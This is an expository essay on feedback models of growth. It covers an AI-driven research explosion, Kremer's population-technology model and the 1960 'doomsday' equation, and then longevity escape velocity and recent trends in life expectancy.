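Ord combines the floor on cycle time and the ceiling on the technology in a sequence of phases. Growth is exponential at first, then accelerates as machines take over research from people. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. It levels off as the technology nears its ceiling.

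The example with a one-month floor follows this sequence. Growth starts at 50% a year, accelerates for 4.7 years, and then stays at 130-fold a year. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, A reaches it in about six and a half years, ignoring the slowdown near the top. At the original pace of one cycle a year, the same climb would take 34 years.

A new approach to the technology could raise the limit on growth. In Burtsev's model, such a breakthrough can start another period of self-amplification after the last one has ended. Solomonoff's list of vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits suggests how computing might pass through several such S-curves, each starting before the previous one has completely levelled off.

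Nobody knows how far above today's AI the ceiling lies. For its simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that, once machines do all AI research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before reaching effective limits. Even the lower figure leaves room for a very large jump. The computing used for AI training, adjusted for better algorithms, had recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate the range represents 6 to 16 years of progress. In the example with a one-month floor, raising the ceiling from the bottom of this range to the top would add less than five years of growth.

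## The long record of population and ideas

Human population growth is the one case in which feedback seems to have accelerated a whole economy. More people produced more ideas, which led to better techniques that could feed more people. For thousands of years the population tended to grow faster as it got larger, until growth slowed in the late twentieth century.

### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into a simple model. It starts with an economy in which N people work a fixed amount of land with technology A. Their output is

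Y = A N^α

where α is below 1, because crowding more people onto the same land leaves each of them with less. Income per person is A N^(α−1).

Following the economist Thomas Malthus, Kremer next assumes that the population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. He simplifies by letting the population adjust instantly, so income stays at the subsistence level and better technology only increases the number of people. If land's share of output, 1 − α, is one third, the population is proportional to the cube of the technology level A, so doubling A makes the population eight times as large.

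Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors. Call it gN, where g is research productivity per person. Since the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology,

growth rate of N = gN/(1 − α)

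The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to the population itself. This is singular growth, with a feedback exponent of 2.

The result holds even when returns to research diminish considerably. If Jones's equation describes research, the feedback exponent becomes 1 + λ − (1 − α)β, and growth reaches a finite-time singularity when the returns to research, r, exceed land's share. With a land share of one third, r need only exceed 1/3 instead of 1, because doubling A multiplies the number of potential inventors by eight instead of two.

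The model does not predict that populous countries will be rich or inventive, since ideas cross borders. Kremer accepts that research productivity may rise with income, which would help explain why India and China produced little research in modern times despite their large populations. This doesn't weaken the feedback between population and technology over the long run, because population in the model grows only after technology has improved, so population growth does not make anyone poorer.

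### Testing it on the whole world and on islands

Kremer compared population with its later growth rate over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. He should have found no relationship if technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population. The last column below applies the 0.52-point estimate to some of his population figures.

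| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year in the period that followed | Growth implied by population alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 800 | 220 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
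| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

When Kremer estimated the power of N from the data, he found that the growth rate rose with N^1.03, or with N^1.22 if he excluded data after 1960. These imply feedback exponents of 2.03 and 2.22. The fit is close from AD 1 until the 1960s, apart from disasters such as the Black Death. It is poor in 4000 BC, when the population grew about 19 times as fast as the fit predicts for its size, but growth was so slow then that the error hardly affects the statistics.

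There is only one world history, with nothing to compare it to, so Kremer also looked for regions that had developed separately. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, flooded the land bridges between several regions. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The table shows how they compared around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

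| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², around 1500 | People per km² in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order as their initial populations. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of all five regions ranking in the same order on both would be 1 in 120.

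The ranking is better evidence than the fitted densities. The model underestimates the population of the Americas by a factor of six. It also requires feedback about six times as strong as the world data suggest, which would have made the Old World's population infinite in the 1570s. Five regions are also a very small sample, and a large land mass has other advantages, such as more species worth domesticating. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on the exact path of world population, which nobody knows well.

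### The curve that ended in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had already published a similar equation, without the economics, in the journal *Science* (*Doomsday*, 1960). They observed that most animals compete with each other as their numbers rise, which slows growth. They reasoned that because people can communicate, a population able to form coalitions might behave like a single player in a game against nature. More members would make the coalition stronger, so growth would speed up.

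They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. The growth rate in this formula is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. The end date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, but 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the paper settled on Friday the 13th. It argued that people would not starve, since technology had always kept up with their numbers, but that they would be "squeezed to death". Kremer presumes that the three engineers were joking. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) carried the story within weeks.

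For three decades the formula erred by predicting too few people. The actual figures here are Kremer's.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth over the next decade | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | – |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year. By the 1980s it was well below the formula's rate, but the population itself had been above the formula's prediction and took longer to fall below it. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates that to around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still above the prediction in 1994. Checking only the total would therefore have seemed to confirm the forecast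 some twenty years after the acceleration had stopped.

In August 2026, with three months to go, the formula gave a population of about 700 billion. The actual population was about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, and three more months of growth would barely change it. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

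### How the loop broke

Human population growth slowed while people were getting richer, whereas Tasmania's sheep stopped multiplying when food ran short. In this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, societies go from many births and many early deaths to few of both.

Kremer shows that accelerating technological progress can itself raise income per person above subsistence. In the simple model, the population adjusts instantly to better technology, but in reality people can only have and raise children so fast. As long as technology improved slowly, births kept up and income stayed near subsistence. Once technology was improving faster than the population could grow, income per person began to rise.

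Higher income at first means that more children survive, but beyond some level it also leads parents to have fewer. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more pay when they spend time raising children, and that education changes what parents want. Worldwide, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

In the old loop, extra output supported more people, some of whom had ideas. After the transition, extra output mostly raised living standards instead. Ideas still raised output, but nothing ensured that more output would produce more researchers. Growth in technology then depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, as in Jones's equation with people doing the research. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes this change in *1960*, named for the year he says the singularity was cancelled.

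The acceleration therefore ended because of a missing link, long before population reached any physical limit. The fitted curve did not show this coming, because income had stayed low for nearly all of the two thousand years it covered. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly below half that level, though no such mechanism exists.

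### Roodman's fit to world output

Population is only one measure of the economy, and output kept growing faster than population after 1960. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) therefore fits a curve that reaches infinity in finite time to the value of everything the world produces, from about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

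Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model, chance events affect later growth. A plague that delays an invention leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly for centuries. The change in output at each instant has three parts: reinvestment proportional to a power of output, steady depreciation, and a random shock. The model gives a range of possible histories, so researchers can use it to measure how surprising the real one was.

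The estimated feedback exponent is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predicted distribution. Projecting the model forward from 2019 gives a median year of 2047 for output to become infinite, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never does.

Roodman does not believe the projection. His model underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and increasingly overestimates it after 1960. With data only through 2000, the median projected date was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data delayed it to 2047, as expected if growth is no longer accelerating.

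The 1 in 10⁶⁹ probability applies only within a model that omits the demographic transition. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a reply by one of Roodman's colleagues, points out that the lack of any rise in growth since 1880 is unsurprising in models with diminishing returns, such as Jones's.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability, which could also mean collapse. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output shoots upward and then falls to zero. He also argues that if every input to the economy depends on output, acceleration is easy to explain in theory, but the fairly steady growth of the richest countries over two centuries is hard to explain.

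### Hanson's growth modes

In Roodman's summary, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) models world output over the same history as a sum of several exponentials, which does not reach infinity in finite time. The exponentials correspond roughly to toolmaking, farming and industry. Each grows at its own constant rate, and the faster ones started out much smaller.

Suppose one part of an economy starts at 100 and grows by 0.1% a year, while another starts at 0.001 and grows by 1%. For eight centuries the total grows at barely more than 0.1% a year, because the fast part is too small to affect it much. The fast part overtakes the slow one after about 1,280 years, and by year 1,600 the whole economy is growing at 0.95% a year. Growth then levels off just below 1%, so the economy's growth rate rises nearly tenfold even though each part grows at a constant rate.

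Hanson's model, a sum of a few exponentials, never reaches infinity. It ends up growing at the rate of its fastest part, so it predicts steady growth like that seen since the industrial revolution. Further acceleration requires a new mode. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier transitions and suggested that in the next mode the world economy would double in a matter of days. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only a few past modes.

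### Whether the data can tell a curve from steps

Kremer's regression cannot distinguish between these accounts. If growth rose in steps, later modes would have both more people and faster growth, so population and growth would still rise together. Growth rates within the farming era, between the steps, would tell them apart. Kremer's figures have the population growing by 0.069% a year after 4000 BC and 0.093% a year after AD 800, when there were 31 times as many people. That looks much more like a steady growth rate than one proportional to population.

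But the population estimate for 4000 BC may be badly wrong. Kremer uses 7 million, from a historical atlas, but also reprints an older series that has 86.5 million. In that series, growth was 0.07% a year before 4000 BC and only 0.01% for the next four thousand years, so the spurt comes before 4000 BC, in a different era.

Figures for output are even less reliable. Roodman cites error ranges for population of 25% either way in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. Estimating output also requires a guess about income. He assumes $400 a person in 10,000 BC and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. This makes income fall slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world income per person fell from $467 to $453 between AD 1 and 1000, while the method of DeLong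 (1998), whose series Hanson used, shows it rising from $404 to $494.

Defenders of the smooth curve have several replies. Kremer points out that random errors would weaken the pattern he found, because when a population estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, and small populations seem to grow quickly. A more serious worry is that the compilers filled gaps in the data with a theory in mind, but Kremer finds that the atlas's compilers, if anything, believed population rose in steps, growing after a major invention and then levelling off. Roodman scaled all his figures up or down by amounts that grew with their age, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

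These replies show that growth was very slow in the distant past and much faster later, which few people doubt, but they don't show what path it took in between. Roodman's check, for example, shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it can't reveal whether growth came in bursts. Kremer's own tests find no break around 1800 in the full data, but they do find one if the data stop in 1960. The objection therefore holds, because the surviving evidence fits both a noisy curve and a few jumps. The island comparison supports the link between people and ideas in either case.

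### If machines take the place of people

Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers. The historical record offers some support, indicating that the loop accelerated growth, at least in bursts, while output and the number of potential inventors rose together. In principle, a machine that does research could restore the broken link between the two.

The strength of the repaired loop would depend on what else output can buy. If the stock of computers is fixed, r must exceed 1, as before. If output can also buy more machines, only natural resources stay fixed. In Roodman's example, where resources have a weight of one tenth, the economy remains unstable for any β below 10. He reworked Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States to suit this kind of model and got a β of about 4. On those assumptions, an economy could still run away even if ideas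 were getting harder to find.

The record provides no test of those assumptions, because people did all the research. Each additional person brought the full range of human abilities, whereas machines may do some research tasks and not others. The record is also no guide to the speed, because a new person took around twenty years to become useful, while a new machine may take months.

The record also cannot show that a new feedback loop would stay closed. Roodman acknowledges that his model leaves out how people divide output between consumption and investment, and why they might change that division as growth speeds up. Parents made a similar choice when they had fewer children as they grew richer. For a new loop to stay closed, the owners of research machines would have to keep spending the proceeds on more research.

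## The rate at which medicine would outrun ageing

Medicine could outrun ageing if it kept improving fast enough, even without a feedback loop like the one that drove population growth. Standard formulas from demography give the required rate.

### The exact threshold

Demographers usually calculate remaining life expectancy from the death rates on a single date. The result describes an imaginary person who faces today's death rate at every future age. Call it e, and let μ be the yearly death rate at the person's present age, x. In a short time dx, the person lives for dx years and then, with probability 1 − μdx, has the life expectancy of someone slightly older:

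e(x) = dx + (1 − μdx) e(x + dx)

Rearranging gives the rate at which e changes with age if medicine stands still:

de/dx = μe − 1

The −1 is the year that has passed. The μe is the life expectancy a person gains by surviving that year, because they no longer face its risk of death. Medicine must therefore add 1 − μe years of life expectancy every year to keep e steady.

The table applies this to a model population in which the death rate is 1% a year at age 60 and doubles every eight years of age.

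| Age | Death rate per year | Remaining life expectancy | Life expectancy medicine must add per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03% | 58.5 years | 11.8 months |
| 40 | 0.18% | 39.3 years | 11.2 months |
| 60 | 1% | 21.9 years | 9.4 months |
| 80 | 5.7% | 9.1 years | 5.8 months |
| 100 | 32% | 2.5 years | 2.2 months |

The usual rule of thumb, that life expectancy must rise by a year every calendar year, is nearly right for the young but too strict for the old. Even so, the condition is no easier to meet at 80 than at 60. Adding even a few months to a short life expectancy takes a large fall in the death rate, and in this model both ages need the same percentage fall.

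### How fast death rates must fall

The model follows the Gompertz law, under which the risk of death rises exponentially with age through most of adult life. *Hacking Aging*, a paper on using medical records to study ageing, puts the doubling time of this risk at about eight years. Each year of age therefore multiplies the risk by 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. If medicine lowers the death rate at every age by 1 − 2^(−1/8), or 8.3% a year, each person's risk stays constant.

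A slower fall in death rates only slows the rise in a person's risk of dying as they age. If death rates fall by 2% a year at every age, that risk doubles every 10.4 years instead of every eight. At 5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years.

De Grey derived his threshold in the same way in 2004, by comparing death rates at consecutive ages. He put the difference at about 10% a year in the age range where most people die, and called a fall in death rates of that size "actuarial escape velocity". His figure is higher than 8.3% because it implies that risk doubles about every seven years.

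People whose risk of death stays constant still die at a constant rate. In the model, a 60-year-old whose risk stays at 1% a year lives another 100 years on average, but an 80-year-old whose risk stays at 5.7% lives only about 18. The researcher Rafal Smigrodzki raised this problem in an exchange reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* (2005). If medicine only keeps pace with ageing, he pointed out, a group of 50-year-olds will have a 50-year-old's risk indefinitely and eventually die out. He concluded that escape velocity would not be enough for people already in their thirties or older.

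De Grey accepted the analysis but said he was predicting something faster. He expected people who only just reached escape velocity to return to a young adult's risk of death within a few decades. Living an average of 1,000 more years requires a risk of 0.1% a year, which in the model is the risk of a 33-year-old.

A small margin above the threshold makes a large difference. Suppose death rates at every age fall by about 9.2% a year, so that a person's own risk falls by 1% a year instead of holding steady. Someone who starts with a risk of 1% then faces 0.99% the next year, 0.98% the year after, and so on forever. These risks add up to 1. That doesn't make death certain, because only the survivors of each year face the next year's risk. The chance of surviving all of them is e^(−1), or about 37%. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms.)

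In general, the chance of never dying of ageing is e^(−μ/m), where μ is the person's risk at the start and m is the rate at which that risk falls. With the same margin of one percentage point, the chance is 84% for someone who starts at age 40 and 0.3% for someone who starts at age 80.

De Grey's best-known claim depends on this steep drop. He wrote in 2004 that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The model gives a similar gap if the Gompertz law holds at extreme ages and nobody dies in accidents. Someone aged almost 104 when death rates start falling has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 150. Someone aged about 97 and a half, a little over six years younger, has the same chance of reaching 1,000.

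### Why one treatment is not enough

To make death rates fall this fast, de Grey proposes repairing the damage that builds up as a side effect of the body's normal chemistry, an approach he named Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006), he argues that this damage does little harm until there is a lot of it, since people function well for about half their lives while it accumulates. If doctors periodically removed enough of it, it would never reach the harmful level.

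He lists seven kinds of damage: lost cells, cells that have become toxic, cancer-causing mutations, mutations in the mitochondria that supply cells with energy, waste inside cells, waste between them, and chemical links that stiffen tissue. Each has its own proposed repair, such as using stem cells to replace lost cells.

The first treatments would be incomplete. De Grey (2007) gives the example of stiffened arteries in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an extract from his book *Ending Aging*. Existing drugs might break some of the chemical links that stiffen the arteries, but other links would need drugs that nobody has developed. He therefore divides damage into "easy" damage, which the first treatments can remove, and "difficult" damage, which they can't.

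Suppose the first treatment makes a 60-year-old biologically 40. It removes 60 years' worth of easy damage and leaves 60 years' worth of difficult damage. At 80, the patient is biologically 60 again, but now has 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 of difficult damage. Repeating the treatment therefore achieves much less, and de Grey suggests a gain of perhaps ten years.

His example implies slightly less. Its numbers only add up if difficult damage makes up two-thirds of the total, so the second treatment takes just under seven years off the patient's biological age and the third only about two. However often doctors repeat the treatment, difficult damage alone makes the patient biologically 60 by the age of 90. The patient has then gained 30 years, and gaining more requires a better treatment.

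### Why the required rate falls

In de Grey's 2006 account, first-generation therapies would halve each kind of damage. A middle-aged patient would become 15 to 20 years younger biologically and then age at about half the normal rate, returning to the original biological age after about 30 years. Researchers would have those 30 years to find a better treatment.

Suppose that each later round also takes 15 years off the patient's biological age and halves the damage that doctors still can't repair. After the second round, the patient ages at a quarter of the normal rate, so 15 biological years take 60 calendar years. After the third, they take 120. The three rounds therefore gain the patient 30, 60 and 120 years, so researchers have twice as long to prepare each round as they had for the one before.

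The same result holds if therapies improve gradually. If damage builds up evenly through life and doctors remove everything they can, the damage left in a patient is proportional to the patient's age multiplied by the share of damage that they can't repair. To keep the remaining damage constant, that share must fall each year by the same percentage that age rises. At 60, a year adds 1/60 to a person's age, so the share must fall by about 1.7% a year, which would halve it in 42 years. The required fall is 0.8% a year at 120 and 0.1% at 1,000.

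De Grey's own figures are close to these. He reports that the therapies must at first double in efficacy roughly every 40 years, meaning that they must halve the damage doctors still cannot repair, and that the required rate then declines. He uses the term "Methuselarity" for the moment when people reach escape velocity, after which the requirement keeps falling.

His estimate comes from a computer model he built with the programmer Chris Phoenix, described in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (Phoenix and de Grey, 2007). The model simulates damage that accumulates and interacts. Phoenix and de Grey first checked that it reproduced the ages at which people die in populations well protected from other causes of death, then simulated therapies, mainly those that repair damage. They concluded that a plausible rate of progress could extend life indefinitely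 once the therapies had reached a minimum efficacy. The close match between 40 and 42 years may be partly luck, since their model is far more detailed than the calculation above.

Reproducing the ages at which people die is a good test of a model of untreated ageing, but it can't show how people would respond to therapies that don't exist. Other models also fit the same pattern. *Foundations of Gerophysics*, a conference report, describes one by the biologist Uri Alon, in which the body produces damage faster with age while its ability to remove damage reaches a limit. Alon's model reproduces both the exponential rise in death rates and the slowdown in that rise at very old ages.

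Whether the required rate of progress declines with age depends on how damage builds up. If irreparable damage grows with the square of age, the share beyond repair must fall by 3.3% a year at 60, twice as fast as if damage grew in proportion to age. The requirement still declines as people get older. If irreparable damage grows exponentially with age, the requirement never declines.

This also explains why the required fall in death rates, 8.3% a year, seemed permanent. That figure rests on the assumption that risk always doubles every eight years. If better repair halves the rate at which patients age, their risk doubles every 16 years, and death rates need to fall by only 4.2% a year to hold that risk steady.

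### Steady progress is enough

De Grey describes each therapy as gaining time for the next, and says in his jet-pack analogy that "the further up you go, the easier it is to go even further". Each therapy gives patients more time to wait for better treatments, but it doesn't speed up the research, which would have continued anyway. The process therefore differs from the feedback in computing, though his description sounds similar.

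Medicine can keep a patient's damage from ever increasing even if progress slows in percentage terms. Let the technology level A be the efficacy of repair, so that A doubles when the damage beyond repair halves. If damage builds up evenly, A only has to grow in proportion to the patient's age, doubling between 60 and 120 and tripling between 60 and 180. A then rises by the same amount every year, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of zero, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

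Temporary slowdowns are also tolerable. If therapies improve faster than necessary for twenty years, patients build up a reserve that can carry them through a slower period. De Grey notes that only the average rate since the first good therapies arrived has to stay above the threshold.

The threshold is lower for species that live longer. For a two-year-old mouse, the same calculation requires the irreparable share to fall at a pace that would halve it every 1.4 years. In de Grey's illustration, a treatment triples the remaining life of two-year-old mice that would otherwise have died a year later. Researchers then have only two years to improve the treatment before the mice are again a year from death, which is too little time to save them. A treatment that gives humans 20 more years of youth gives researchers 20 years to improve it.

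De Grey expects steady progress over such a period because, he argues, refining a working technology is much more predictable than inventing it. His evidence is the history of powered flight. Inventors failed for centuries, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic within 24 years, the first jet airliner flew 22 years after that, and Concorde followed 20 years later.

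In the talk *Longevity Escape Velocity and the Singularity* (2007), de Grey asks why there are no flying cars and nobody has gone to Mars, and answers that people "can't be bothered". Public enthusiasm for longer life may well last longer than enthusiasm for faster aircraft. But a technology can also stop improving because the next step is too difficult or expensive, and the example of one successful industry is little evidence of how often that happens.

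### Damage that appears later

Critics doubt that de Grey's seven kinds of damage are the only ones that matter. *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006) points to epimutations, changes in whether a gene is switched on, which de Grey's list includes only where they cause cancer. De Grey had cited a mouse study as evidence that epimutations build up more slowly in old age. Estep replies that the slowdown occurred only in mice with an altered gene, and that in normal mice epimutations kept increasing at every age tested.

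De Grey answers that these changes accumulate too slowly to cause trouble until people are several times as old as anyone is today. That is a reasonable defence of his first therapies, which only need to add about 30 years, but a much weaker one of escape velocity, because people who escaped ageing would eventually reach those ages.

De Grey accepts the general point. As doctors repair more kinds of damage, he expects new kinds to appear that will eventually be fatal unless researchers learn to repair them too. Since none of these kills people at today's ages, there should be time to study them. He also predicts that researchers will increasingly anticipate such problems before they become dangerous.

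Much therefore depends on how early doctors can detect new damage. If it builds up gradually, they could find it in healthy 100-year-olds decades before it killed anyone. The oldest patients would also reach each new age first, so doctors could use their illnesses to anticipate problems in everyone younger. If the damage instead caused little detectable change until it became lethal, the first generation to reach that age might die before a treatment was ready. The smooth decline in the required rate assumes that this doesn't happen.

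De Grey says that all the main parts of ageing need solutions because people are "only as strong as our weakest link", although progress on some parts can gain time for the rest. If researchers repaired six kinds of damage almost perfectly but made no progress on the seventh, the seventh would limit lifespan. Patients could then still die even if the average rate of progress were far above the threshold.

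### Whether repair works at all

Estep was writing about a *Technology Review* challenge that asked scientists to show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The judges considered his group's entry the best of three but decided it had not shown this. They described SENS as speculative but not "demonstrably wrong". Estep objected that none of the judges were experts on ageing. He also said that an untested plan mixing real science with speculation is extremely difficult to disprove.

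Both sides can be right. The judges' verdict means only that nobody had ruled the plan out, which is much weaker than evidence that it would work.

Many specialists opposed SENS. Twenty-eight researchers signed *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). The website senescence.info cites their paper when summarising two worries about SENS: that it would further damage public trust in a field with a long history of false anti-ageing claims, and that it could divert money from more promising research. Huber Warner argued in a later critique that SENS was so unlikely to succeed that scientists shouldn't pursue it. In *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006), de Grey welcomed the critique's measured tone but said its conclusion rested on factual and logical errors.

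A more cautious objection is that scientists don't yet know enough to say whether ending human ageing is realistic. Vijg and Campisi (2008), in *Puzzles, promises and a cure for ageing*, accept that researchers can change the lifespans of yeast, worms, flies and mice, but argue that scientists first need to better understand what these interventions act on and what directly causes decline with age.

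De Grey replies that repair requires less understanding than other approaches. A drug that alters the body's chemistry may have unpredictable side effects. Repair leaves the chemistry alone and removes its by-products, much as someone can take out the rubbish without knowing how everything in the kitchen works. In support of the general idea, *Hacking Aging* notes that no natural law requires the risk of death to rise exponentially with age, and that it can rise very slowly, stay constant for long periods or even fall.

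But the proposed repairs are often drastic interventions. De Grey's repair for mitochondria would put modified copies of mitochondrial genes into the cell's chromosomes, and he acknowledges that no gene therapy could safely reach every cell. His cancer proposal would stop cells throughout the body from lengthening the protective ends of their chromosomes, so doctors would have to keep replacing any tissue that depends on constant cell division. It is hard to accept that either repair would barely interfere with the body.

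*SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* compares de Grey's approach with a rival framework that classifies the biological processes behind age-related decline. Both attribute ageing to many causes, and the paper reports that recent research has found these processes to be connected. Repairing one kind of damage could therefore slow another, but damage elsewhere could also keep undoing a repair.

By 2024 the field had much more money. *Inflated expectations* (Gems, Okholm and Lemoine, 2024) describes a Saudi-backed foundation that plans to spend about $1 billion a year on ageing research, especially on treatments. De Grey had suggested in 2004 that perhaps $100 million a year would give a high chance of a major success in mice within a decade. Gems and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to shift from studying the biology of ageing to developing treatments.

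### From mice to people

Results in mice may not carry over to people. The best-known way to extend a mouse's life is to feed it much less, and some gerontologists predicted that drugs with the same effect could lengthen human life by about 20%. De Grey doubted this, observing that severe dieting adds roughly the same absolute time in every species studied, between six months and a year. That is a large gain for a mouse but only about 1% of a human life.

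He uses this to argue for repair, which removes damage directly instead of triggering the body's response to hunger. That avoids one known reason for failure, but it doesn't show that a repair developed in mice would work in humans, who live about thirty times as long and may accumulate kinds of damage that mice don't live long enough to develop.

In 2004, de Grey proposed testing repair treatments on mice of a long-lived strain at two-thirds of their normal lifespan, with the aim of trebling the time they had left. Success would be strong evidence that repair can work in a mammal that is already ageing. But it would test only the first round of treatment, because mice die too soon to benefit from the next. Researchers could learn whether later rounds can keep up with the damage that earlier ones leave behind only by studying patients who had already lived for decades after the first.

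## How fast medicine improves, and whether it speeds itself up

In rich countries, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old is rising by about one month a year. Longevity escape velocity at that age would require a rise of eight to nine months a year. The better-known figure of three months a year is for life expectancy at birth in whichever country holds the record, and much of that rise came from preventing deaths among the young.

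### The record since 1840

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the highest life expectancy of any country had risen by three months a year for 160 years. New Zealand held the women's record until 1950, followed by Norway until the 1980s and then Japan (Los Angeles Times, *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*). The men's record rose slightly more slowly.

Experts have repeatedly predicted limits to life expectancy that proved too low. In 1928, the statistician Louis Dublin put the maximum possible life expectancy below 65, a limit New Zealand had already exceeded. According to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, such limits were exceeded an average of five years after publication. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2021) still described the rise in maximum life expectancy as unbroken.

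Other demographers doubt that there was ever a single trend. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that life expectancy rose faster while societies were defeating infectious diseases and more slowly once most of the gains came from treating heart disease. Recent figures for Japanese women support this view. *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that their life expectancy rose from 87.1 years in 2015 to 87.6 in 2019, half the increase the old trend would have given.

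### The slowdown

Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, examined the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Gains in life expectancy slowed in almost all of these places. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* names South Korea and Hong Kong as the exceptions. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

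Each extra year of life expectancy also requires a large fall in death rates. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on lifespan.io, reports the study's estimates that death rates would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3% to raise women's from 88 to 89. If death rates fall by 1.4% a year, those gains would take about seven years for men and sixteen for women.

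These are all life expectancies for a single year, which an epidemic can lower temporarily. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows cohorts, meaning people born in the same year, in 23 countries. Among those born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years. At the earlier pace, people born in 1980 in the country with the highest life expectancy would have lived to 100 on average, but no cohort reaches that average in the forecasts.

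Forecasts of this kind have been too low before. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, one underestimated the best country's life expectancy by an average of 2.4 years. But every method's error was smaller than the gap between its new forecasts and the old trend, so past bias alone probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

Most of this slowdown has little to do with ageing. In Switzerland, falling death rates among children under five added 0.24 years per cohort in the earlier period and 0.07 in the later one, because few early deaths remained to prevent. The contribution from people over 60 fell only from 0.11 to 0.09. The rise before the slowdown was likewise weak evidence of progress against ageing. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* reports that life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in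 2007, while gains from age 65 onwards were slow and probably slowing further.

### The distance to the threshold

Escape velocity depends on the death rates of people who are already old. According to the OECD's *Life expectancy*, a 65-year-old man in OECD countries could expect to live another 18.5 years in 2024, and a woman another 21.6. Between the mid-1990s and 2012, these figures grew by 1.6 years per decade for men and 1.4 for women. Since then, they have grown by 0.9 years per decade for men and 0.8 for women.

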